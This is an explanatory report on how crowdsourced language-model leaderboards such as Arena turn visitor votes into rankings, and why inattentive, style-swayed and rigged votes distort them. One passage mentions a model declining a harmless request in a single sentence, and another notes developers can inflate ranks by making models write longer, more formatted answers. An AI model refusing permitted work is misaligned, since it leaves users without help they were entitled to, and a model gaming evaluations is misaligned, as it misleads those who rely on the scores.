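# Why votes on crowdsourced language-model comparison platforms can be unreliable

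## How a visitor's vote becomes a model's rank

Crowdsourced comparison platforms are websites that rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The platform uses many of these votes to compute a ranking. This method works for requests with no single right answer, such as a poem or a travel plan, but it makes the ranking depend on how strangers vote. Some vote without reading the answers, some judge the answers by their appearance, some have no real preference, and a few want a particular model to win.

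Arena is the largest of these platforms. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena until it dropped the "LM" on 28 January 2026. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. By June 2026 the platform had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month, according to the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

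*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) points out that the developers of several automatic benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, validate their tests by showing that the results correlate with Arena's. An error in Arena's votes can therefore become part of the standard used to judge other benchmarks.

### One battle, start to finish

A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a polite letter to a landlord. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or keep chatting with both until one seems better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A vote for A or B is called a decisive vote. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and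 sends the next prompt to a new pair, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. The exchange from prompt to vote is called a battle.

Hiding the models' names keeps visitors from voting for a brand. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the rankings. Neither do votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

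Arena gives its voters very little guidance. In *How It Works*, it tells them only to "decide which answer best fits your needs". Chiang and colleagues deliberately asked only for a comparison, which needs no shared scale, because they reasoned that they could not hold a large, shifting crowd to one grading rubric. As a result, one visitor may vote for the more accurate answer and another for the shorter one, and their votes do not record the reason.

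Visitors come to Arena mostly for the models, since it offers leading systems free of charge, including some that cost money elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues expected the free service and the freedom to type any prompt to keep visitors engaged. Zhao and colleagues see a weakness in this arrangement because free access rewards people for asking questions, but nothing rewards them for voting well. Arena does not pay its voters. Curiosity about which models answered gives visitors a reason to vote, but pressing any of the four buttons reveals the names.

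Arena had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and since 12 May 2026 it has also counted the votes from these battles, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Visitors in these chats came to talk to one model and were then asked to compare two. They can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps from these chats picks a winner.

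Other leaderboards use the same design, including the independent WildVision Arena, which ranks models that read images, and Arena's own leaderboards for web design and web search.

### From win rates to scores

A pile of battle results does not rank anything by itself. Model A may have beaten B, and B may have beaten C, while A and C have hardly met. To get one number per model, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It assumes that each competitor has a single strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess ratings, with *a* and *b* as the scores of models A and B, the formula is:

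P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. Multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to points on the chess scale. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between ratings.

The formula also runs backwards, from a win rate *p* to a gap in points:

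a − b = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes against model B. Its odds of winning are 64 to 36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives 100. A 64% win rate therefore puts A about 100 points ahead of B.

| Share of wins for the stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
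| 91% | 400 |

In the top row, the models are seven points apart, and the stronger one wins 51 votes in a hundred, one more than it would in an even match. When models are this close, small faults in the votes are enough to change their order.

With many models, the software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the scores imply that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Inferring results this way makes efficient use of scarce votes, but it also means that a false vote between B and C can shift A's expected record against C, even if nobody cast a false vote between A and C. Arena originally published Elo scores, the running ratings used in competitive chess, but switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better suited to statistical estimation, as Chiang and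 colleagues explain.

The basic formula covers only wins (1) and losses (0), but the method of Chiang and colleagues accepts any value in between. A tie is usually coded as 0.5, half a win for each side. The ranking code that the Berkeley team made public treated "both are bad" the same way, so a visitor who thinks both answers excellent has the same effect on the scores as one who thinks both useless. Suppose that in 100 battles A wins 50, B wins 20 and 30 end in a tie or "both are bad". If those 30 count as half a win for each side, A's share is 65% and its lead is 108 points. If they are dropped, A has 50 wins out of 70, or 71%, and its lead is 159 points. Undecided votes therefore bring the two models' scores closer together. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" alone made up 20.6% of votes in August 2024.

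### Which models meet

Arena chooses which two models each visitor compares, and it has changed its method several times. The rule in the founding paper favoured the pair for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, estimating win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with pairs drawn at random. The saving was much smaller for the models' scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairs.

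By May 2025, Arena was using fixed weights to choose models for battles. A new model got five times the normal weight until it had 3,000 votes, and a model in the top ten got three times. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, made the odds "typically uniform" and gave extra exposure for new or leading models as an example of an exception. The newest version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform rule but omits that example. Under both policies, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, because developers also use the site to test unreleased models under code names. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more.

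If the software counted every vote equally, the most frequent pairings would dominate the fit and distort the scores. Arena therefore weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. If A meets B four times as often as it meets C, each vote between A and C counts four times as much as a vote between A and B. Arena argues that its scores stay unbiased whatever odds it sets for each pairing. The weighting does correct for the odds, but it also applies to careless votes, so a careless vote in a rare pairing distorts the scores more than the same vote in a common one.

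### What the margin of error covers

Arena shows a 95% confidence interval next to each score to account for sampling error, since a different group of visitors would have produced a slightly different score. Until July 2025, Arena estimated this error by resampling the recorded votes many times and measuring how much the scores changed. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing. Arena has also released the ranking code as a free package, so anyone can repeat the calculation on the votes it publishes.

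The interval shrinks as votes come in. Suppose A truly wins 64% of its battles with B. After 1,000 votes between them, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 61% to 67%, which puts A's lead between 78 and 123 points. After 100,000 votes, the interval for the lead is 98 to 102 points.

Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models have scores of 1500, 1490 and 1470, each give or take 8 points. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a spread of 1 to 2, and Arena treats them as tied. The third interval is entirely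 below both, so that model can only rank third.

This arithmetic assumes that each vote reflects the visitor's actual preference. If one visitor in twenty mixes up left and right and presses the wrong button, A's true win rate of 64% is recorded as 62.6%, and its lead of 100 points shrinks to 89. After 100,000 votes, the interval runs from about 87 to 92, which excludes the true lead of 100. Arena's *FAQ* tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". That is true for sampling error, but if many voters make the same mistake, extra votes only make the wrong number look more certain.

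Chiang and colleagues tested whether their confidence intervals cover the true scores as often as they should, and found that they do. However, they used votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the test included no careless or dishonest votes. The paper also uses standard errors that remain valid when real win rates do not follow the formula exactly, but these do not correct for such votes.

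Arena has found shared errors in its own data. In votes from converted chats, voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model the visitor had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect to the Bradley-Terry fit, which estimates the size of the effect and removes it from the scores. This works for a bias that somebody has noticed and that can be detected from the recorded data, such as a preference for one side of the screen, but nobody can tell from a single vote whether the visitor failed to read the answers.

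### Votes that mislead

In this report, a low-quality vote is one that gives little or misleading information about which answer the voter would prefer after reading both fairly. The standard is the voter's own taste, so someone who reads two poems carefully and picks the one a critic would reject has still cast a good vote.

Nobody asks Arena's voters to reread the answers, so the gap between their votes and their considered preferences is hard to measure. Chiang and colleagues came closest in the founding paper, using careful expert judgments as a substitute. They had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B. The students judged blind and checked facts, spending three to five minutes on each battle. The original voters agreed with one expert on 73% of battles and with the other on 78%, while the two experts agreed with each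 other on 90%. The researchers attributed most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

The same check gives a rough idea of how this affects a score. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the battles according to the visitors, and 87% and 89% according to the experts. Under the formula, those results give it a lead of about 250 points by the visitors' votes and 330 to 370 by the experts'. These figures are only a guide, because a sample of 160 is small and an expert's preference is not the voter's own. The visitors picked the right winner but made the contest look closer than the experts thought it was. That does little harm when one model is far stronger, but it could matter a good deal when two are nearly level.

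Zhao and colleagues sort bad votes into three kinds by their source. Inattentive votes, which they call "apathetic", come from visitors who wanted the free model and vote without properly reading the answers. Rigged votes, which they call "adversarial", come from someone who wants to move a chosen model, the target model, up or down the table regardless of the quality of the answers. Arbitrary votes come from visitors who read both answers and try to be fair, but find no firm reason to prefer one and might have voted the other way on another day.

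These votes affect the scores differently. A visitor who clicks at random pulls every contest towards 50–50, even when one model is better. Rigging moves the scores in whichever direction the rigger chooses. Arbitrary votes also end up near 50–50, but that is the correct result if the two answers are equally good, so Zhao and colleagues do not call such votes noise.

Their scheme leaves out at least two problems, the first of which is style. A visitor may read both answers and vote honestly for the one they prefer, yet be swayed more by length, tidy headings or a friendly tone than by content. This voter is neither inattentive nor dishonest, and the choice isn't arbitrary, because the same visitor would probably make it again tomorrow. Random clicks largely cancel out, but a consistent taste for long answers keeps favouring the same models. Arena therefore applies style control, a correction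 that estimates how much length and formatting sway votes and removes that effect from the scores.

The other omission is voters' standards, which differ between people and drift over time. The definition of a low-quality vote fits less neatly here, since each voter may have reported their opinion faithfully. The fault arises when the platform pools their votes as if everyone had applied the same standard. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models, and found that visitors increasingly rated both answers bad. The fit counts a "both are bad" vote from 2023 and one from 2024 alike, as half a win for each model, though the later voter may have rejected answers that the earlier one would have accepted.

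## Votes cast without reading

The simplest kind of bad vote comes from a visitor who never read the answers. Someone who needs a letter to a landlord is satisfied once one usable letter appears. Comparing it with the other letter takes extra work, and one careful vote has almost no effect among tens of millions.

Reading both answers properly takes time. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of people working with a chatbot, participants spent an average of 81 seconds reviewing a single response before they started to evaluate it, or 55 seconds if the chatbot had first asked them clarifying questions. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena's battles, which have two responses each, spent three to five minutes per battle.

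Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study similar votes that ChatGPT collects when it shows a user two answers and asks which is better. They regard users as the best judges of answers to their own questions, but see no easy way to check whether a user judged carefully. A company that hires annotators can test them with questions whose answers it already knows, or ask the same question twice. Both methods require control over the questions, but on these platforms visitors write the questions.

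Bored visitors can also leave without voting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that only 36% of conversations on compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government, ended in a final vote. Those who vote may therefore be more interested than the average visitor. But compar:IA, like Arena, reveals the models' names only after a visitor gives some feedback, so some people may vote just to see the names.

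### What coin flips do to a score

Suppose that a share *r* of votes are coin flips, and that the rest are what careful readers would choose. Let *p* be model A's true win rate against model B. The careful votes contribute (1 − r)p to A's recorded win rate, and the coin flips contribute half their number:

recorded win rate = (1 − r)p + r/2

Cai and Li write the same relation as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin flipper to 1 for a perfect judge. The two formulas are identical when η = 1 − r, but theirs makes it easier to see that A's edge over 50% shrinks in proportion to the share of coin flips.

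If A wins 64% of careful votes but a tenth of all votes are coin flips, the careful votes give A 57.6% of the total and the coin flips add 5%, which makes 62.6%. A's lead of 100 points then appears as 89. The result is the same as in the earlier example, where one visitor in twenty pressed the wrong button, because a coin flip goes against the voter's real preference half the time.

| Coin-flip share | Recorded win rate (true rate 64%) | Recorded lead (true lead 100 points) | Extra votes needed to separate two close models |
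|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.9% | 99 | 2% |
| 5% | 63.3% | 95 | 11% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 89 | 23% |
| 20% | 61.2% | 79 | 56% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 49 | 300% |

The last column follows from the fact that sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. If 10% of votes are coin flips, a model's measured edge falls to 90% of its true size, so the error must also fall to 90% of its former size for the edge to be as easy to detect. That takes 1/(1 − r)² = 1/0.81, or about 1.23 times as many votes. For example, if a model truly wins 51% of its battles with a rival, it takes about 9,600 votes to bring the 95% margin of error down to its one-point edge. With 10% coin flips, the edge is 0.9 points and it takes about 11,900 votes.

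Random votes shrink wide rating gaps proportionally more than narrow ones. If 10% of votes are cast at random, a true lead of 400 points appears as a lead of 327. Even a model that careful readers always prefer would win only 95% of the recorded votes, which limits its measured lead to 511 points.

As long as some voters are careful, random votes don't change which model is ahead on average, because they move a true win rate above 50% closer to 50% but not below it. The order of a whole leaderboard also stays the same on average if every pairing counts equally, which Arena's weighting is meant to achieve. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks models by their average win rate against the field, and evenly spread random votes move all of those averages towards 50% by the same factor. Ranks still change by chance, mostly among models with close neighbours or few votes.

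This result depends on random votes being spread evenly across models. Suppose that if every voter read the answers, A would win 64% of its battles against the field and B would win 63%. If A's answers are so long that a fifth of its voters give up and click at random, while only a twentieth of B's do, A's recorded rate falls to 61.2% and B's to about 62.4%. B is now ahead, and collecting more votes would only make the wrong order look more certain. It is unknown whether careless votes cluster like this on Arena.

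### Careless votes that are not random

A visitor in a hurry may vote by habit, for example by always clicking the left-hand answer. If the platform assigns sides at random, these votes have the same effect as coin flips, because either model is equally likely to be on the left. The habit biases the results only when a model appears on one side more often than the other. If two models are equally good, one is always on the left, and a tenth of visitors always click left, the left-hand model will win 55% of the votes and lead by 35 rating points.

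Evidence of one-sided clicking is mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper presenting a dataset of annotators' choices between pairs of answers, reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer. It does not establish whether annotators favoured the answer they read last or better models had supplied more of the second answers. On compar:IA, in a sample of a few hundred votes, the left-hand answer won 50% or 49% of decisive votes when the site delivered both answers in the same way. That rules out a large overall lean, but habitual left-clickers and right-clickers could still be cancelling each other out.

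Another shortcut is to press "tie" every time, which pulls a win rate towards 50% as far as coin flips do but adds less random noise. An impatient visitor might also pick whichever answer finishes first. The French data show no clear sign of this. Among 80,205 votes on answers that appeared word by word, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points.

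The way an answer appeared on the screen mattered much more. From March 2026, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer when a visitor sent a prompt that the same model had already answered. A fresh answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it, typically over about four seconds, while a stored one appeared in a fraction of a second. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to tag a text as complete, and 7 points more likely to tag it as incorrect, when it appeared all at once.

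The researchers offer two explanations. People may give credit for work they can see happening, or they may skim a block of text that arrives all at once. The penalty was 48 points for long answers and 19 for short ones, which fits skimming, but a finer test of the effect of length was inconclusive. If people do skim, their inattentive votes all lean the same way, which does more harm than random voting. If a platform regularly delivered one model's answers in a single burst, that model would keep losing votes for a reason unrelated to its text.

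### An experiment with scrambled votes

Zhao and colleagues tested how random votes affect a real leaderboard. They ranked 64 models using about 55,000 published Arena votes and treated that ranking as correct. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and recomputed the ranks of three small models, two from Meta's Llama 2 family and one from Mistral.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
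|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and the other down, while the third did not move. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places when 5% of the votes were random and rose five when 10% were. This looks like chance, because a steady bias would have kept moving it in the same direction. The paper gives only one rank for each case, so a second set of random votes might have produced quite different moves.

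The experiment shows that a modest number of careless votes can reshuffle a small leaderboard. It is weaker evidence about Arena today, mainly because the dataset is small. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, an average of at most about 1,800 each. That is normal for this dataset, but it gives each model's score a margin of error of about ±16 points even before any votes are scrambled. If the 64 models were spread evenly over 400 points, neighbours would be about six points apart, so their ranks would already be uncertain by two or three places in either direction.

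By a rough calculation, the randomness from replacing a tenth of 1,800 votes with coin flips typically moves a model's score by about four points. The model could pass five others this way only if the scores are tightly packed or chance produces an unusually large shift. With 25 times as many votes, the typical shift would be less than one point. Newly listed models are still vulnerable to larger shifts, since Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes.

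The three models also sat in the middle of the table, where a few points can separate several models, so the experiment does not show how easily the top model would lose first place. The original votes presumably already included some careless ones, so the scrambling added to an unknown share of them. The 10% is also an assumption. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how ordinary visitors behave on these platforms and say they had no way to estimate the real share.

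### How common careless votes are

Votes alone cannot show how many voters were paying attention. Cai and Li give an example in which model A wins 60% of the votes. This could happen if every voter was attentive and A is slightly better. It could also happen if A is always better but only a fifth of the voters paid attention and the rest chose at random. To distinguish these cases, Cai and Li propose having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen answer pairs, which gives a true win rate to compare with the users' votes.

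Arena's public records do little to identify people who vote without reading. The log of 1.8 million votes that Chen and colleagues used in their study of rising standards includes the time of each vote and the length of the answers, but not how long the visitor spent reading. It contains 491,867 voter identifiers, with an average of fewer than four votes each. On *3D Arena* (2025), an open site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, the median voter cast eight votes. With so few votes, someone who votes at random is hard to distinguish from an honest voter with unusual taste. This also limits methods such as *am-ELO* (2025) that estimate each voter's reliability.

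Surge AI, which has a rival leaderboard, claims that Arena's voters "spend two seconds skimming" before they click, but this is a competitor's complaint and can't substitute for a measurement. The statistician Tamara Broderick, who worked on a study of how fragile these rankings are, is more cautious. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, she says that voters may have misclicked or not paid attention, and that nobody can know what they were thinking.

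The most useful figures come from a much smaller site, described in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). AI agents trained ten language models, and people compared them in blind battles with the same voting options as Arena. The first round took place online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models in San Francisco. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. They also discarded every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test, along with other votes they considered noisy. They kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) in the second.

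Yet voters passed nearly all the attention checks, 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Each check was a battle, mixed in with the ordinary ones, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. The method works even though visitors write their own prompts, because the platform only has to make one of the answers off-topic.

The two results are consistent because the tests catch different behaviour. The attention check catches only people who don't look at the answers at all, since a visitor who asked about train tickets can spot an answer about volcanoes from its first line. The reading-time test also catches people who look but don't read to the end. In the second round, the models' typical answers averaged around 400 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 300 English words. Reading two such answers in full takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace, and many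 people will have made up their minds before then.

Some of the rejected votes were probably sound. A visitor who already knows the answer to a maths question can vote as soon as the two results appear, and the rule about browsers discards a person's slow votes along with the fast ones. The reading-time test can also accept votes cast without reading, because someone can leave the page open while doing something else.

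Applying the formula to the two tests gives a rough range. If coin flippers fail an attention check half the time, two failures in 102 suggest that about 4% of votes were coin flips, and six in 167 suggest about 7%. With so few failures, the true share in either round could be as high as 15%, or higher if the checks left out people whose browsers the researchers had excluded. Treating every rejected vote as a coin flip, an extreme assumption, gives 23% in the first round and 9% in the second. A true lead of 100 points would appear as about 96 points if 4% of votes were coin flips, and as about 76 if 23% were.

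The share of rejected votes fell from 23% to 9% between the rounds, although the tests were the same and the models' answers had become slightly longer on average, which should have made the reading-time test harder to pass. The most likely reason is that a different mix of people voted. If so, no single rate of careless voting will apply to every crowd.

That makes it risky to apply these numbers to Arena. People at a conference on language models know what such votes are for, and many study these systems for a living. The models on the site were small and experimental, so attendees had little reason to use it except to judge them, whereas Arena attracts people who want free access to the best models available. These are reasons to expect more careless votes on Arena. However, a conference visitor trying a demonstration between talks may type a throwaway question and care less about the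 answer than an Arena user who needs a letter written.

Other open platforms have started to require some attention from voters, but they publish little about how much they get. *SlopBench* (2026) describes a site where visitors pick the more clichéd of two texts and votes cast too quickly are rejected. It reports 1,587 accepted votes, but its full vote log is not public, so outsiders cannot work out how many people voted too quickly. *Music Arena* (2025), a site for comparing computer-generated music, records how long people listen and unlocks the voting buttons after four seconds of each track. That is short compared with the listening times in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which reports that annotators comparing pieces of music took a median of 13.5 seconds per clip and a mean of 22.8. Listening is easier to monitor than reading, because a platform can detect when a clip is playing but not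 whether anyone is reading a text.

For Arena itself, the closest thing to an estimate comes from the expert check in its founding paper, where GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was six to eight percentage points lower among visitors than among experts. If random votes caused the whole difference, they made up between 16% and 21% of the votes. This probably overstates the problem because it counts honest mistakes as random votes, and the small sample makes the figure imprecise. The check also dates from Arena's first year, but inattention does not seem to have grown during 2024. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat at about 66.5% that year, whereas more random voting would have pulled it towards 50%.

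## Votes decided by length, formatting and tone

A visitor who skims two answers can see which is longer, which has headings and bullet points, and which sounds friendlier. Noticing a wrong date or a missing step requires careful reading. Appearance can be a useful guide, since a longer answer often covers more of the question, but visitors who rely on it will sometimes pick the worse answer.

Unlike random clicks, these mistakes can change which model is ahead. Suppose careful readers would prefer model A to model B 52% of the time, but B always writes the longer answer. If 5% of visitors click at random, A still wins 51.9% of the votes. If those visitors pick the longer answer instead, A wins 49.4% and falls behind.

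Developers can exploit this bias in a way they can't exploit random votes. Making a model write longer answers with more headings is easy, and usually takes far fewer resources than making it more accurate.

Votes correlate strongly with answer length before any adjustment for other factors. Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling, runs a rival leaderboard that occasionally asks users of a chat application to compare two answers. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't separate bias towards length from quality, because the longer answers may also have been better.

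### How style control works

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Arena despite being a small, cheap model, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024) to find out how much of this was due to presentation.

The method starts by measuring four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, with *f* as the amount in each answer, the software computes a normalised difference:

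z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives a *z* of about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but about 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The software then rescales each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary across all battles. If the standard deviation for length were 0.33, an answer twice as long as the other would score one unit.

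Next, the software adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry fit, so that the gap between the two models' scores, *a* − *b*, becomes:

effective gap = (a − b) + 174 × (γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each γ is the coefficient for one feature, and the 174 converts it to points on the chess scale. The software estimates these coefficients and the models' scores together from the votes. Arena later used the same technique to correct for the advantage of the left-hand answer.

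LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, which is equivalent to about 43 points. If two models are equally strong but one writes an answer longer by one standard deviation, that answer should win about 56% of the votes. An ordinary fit would give its model a 43-point lead. The style-controlled fit attributes that lead to length and gives the two models the same score. A style-controlled score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers and its rivals' had the same length and formatting.

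The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first. Formatting mattered more than length for Claude 3 Opus, which rose to 8th when only formatting was corrected for but only to 14th when only length was.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena also publishes the uncorrected scores for text, vision, search and documents. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default for web search, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

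### How much style counts

The RSI Arena study, in which people compared models trained by AI agents, gives newer estimates. The table lists them beside Arena's 2024 figures. Brackets show the value in points.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round (2026) | RSI Arena, second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43) | 0.169 (29) | 0.394 (68) |
| Lists | 0.031 (5) | 0.294 (51) | 0.222 (39) |
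| Headers | 0.024 (4) | −0.007 (−1) | 0.117 (20) |
| Bold | 0.019 (3) | 0.223 (39) | −0.007 (−1) |
| All four together | 0.323 (56) | 0.679 (118) | 0.726 (126) |

The individual coefficients from 2026 are unstable. Bold text, for example, seems to affect votes in the first round but not in the second. The samples are small, with 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370, which includes zero.

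Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the effects of these features are hard to estimate separately. LMSYS's coefficient for lists was 0.031 when the fit included length and 0.111 when it did not. The combined effect of the features is easier to trust than the individual coefficients. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features gains a similar amount in both rounds of RSI Arena, about twice as much as it did on Arena in 2024.

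A standard deviation may cover a wider difference in style on RSI Arena, where one model's median answer in the first round had 61 tokens and another's had 519. The comparison therefore doesn't show that voters have come to care twice as much about style. Arena's own coefficients were "fairly stable" from April to July 2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of these wins were probably deserved, because the three lowest-rated models often gave very short answers to questions that needed more. A fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters, which is too short for many questions.

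Style also accounted for the top model's lead. Before style control, NVIDIA Instruct, the chipmaker's own assistant, ranked first with a score of 1,182, and the best agent-trained model, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had trained, scored 1,161. After style control, they scored 1,094 and 1,095, respectively. Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained models from 365 points to 208.

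The second round gives a rough check on the correction. GPT-6 Astra had trained its model further, and the median answer had dropped from 519 tokens to 305. Without style control, the model's deficit to NVIDIA Instruct grew from 21 points to 93. With style control, the two stayed roughly level, and the model's lead went from 1 point to 7. A working correction should produce this result when a model's answers get shorter but no worse. But the other models and the questions had changed too, which may also have affected the scores.

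### When a preference for style is genuine

Many people have good reason to like a clear layout. Someone cooking from a phone is better off with numbered steps than with a dense paragraph, even if both contain the same recipe. If that person reads both answers and votes for the steps, the vote is a valid expression of their preference. Style control removes the effect of this vote along with the effect of a vote from someone who saw a list and read no further.

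It is not possible to tell from the votes alone which kind is more common. LMSYS accepts that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation, and writes in its post on human preference that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

Raw votes and style-controlled scores can differ widely, as they did for the two leading models on RSI Arena. In their direct battles during a final round of voting, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and the Astra-trained model 18, with eight undecided, yet their style-controlled scores were level. People preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers as written, but the style-controlled scores suggest they would have had little preference if both models had written in the same style.

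Which score is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot to use without customizing it has reason to look at the uncorrected scores, since they will get the model's usual layout. A company building its own product on a model can change the layout with a line of instructions, so the corrected score is the better guide.

Scale AI met this problem with OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text when called through its API. Scale AI left the answers unchanged, and o3 ranked ninth. Correcting for formatting moved it up to fifth, so its low rank partly reflected a setting that a developer could easily change.

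### Useful length and padding

Arena's formula counts tokens but does not measure what they contribute, so 200 tokens of worked reasoning change *z* by the same amount as 200 tokens of repetition. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. If voters favor the answer for its explanation, the fit may attribute some of that preference to length and score the model too low.

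This is hard to avoid because of how the fit estimates the length coefficient. Each model's own score absorbs its usual performance, so the length coefficient comes largely from battles in which a model writes more or less than usual relative to its rival. Refusals are a common cause of such differences. If model A declines a harmless request in one sentence and model B answers it in full, B wins because it was helpful, but the result also counts as a long answer beating a short one. Enough battles like this would make the length coefficient too large, and style control would then penalise long-winded models too much.

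Style control can also correct too little. In the first round of RSI Arena, the models' median answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their uncorrected ratings, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. After style control, the correlation was still 0.72. The models that wrote more may simply have been better, or the correction may have left much of the bias in place. Ten models are too few to tell which.

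A platform could test the effect of length by showing some visitors a concise answer and others the same answer with padding, then comparing how often each version wins. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. The French comparison of identical texts came close to this, but it varied the texts' appearance rather than their length.

The correction also applies a single coefficient to every kind of request. Extra length may improve a travel plan and spoil a limerick, but the correction deducts the same number of points from both. Arena treats web search separately, which addresses one such difference, but most text requests still share one set of coefficients.

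### Friendly answers win votes

Visitors can also notice a chatbot's tone without checking the content. LMArena studied tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). It had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and classify the chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". LMArena instructed the model to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was cheerful or sad. It then added the tone ratings and the number of emoji to the fit alongside length and formatting.

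Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, which are calm and factual, lost to every other tone except "negative". Even "very negative" answers beat them, with 54% of votes. Arena thinks this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed if it declines.

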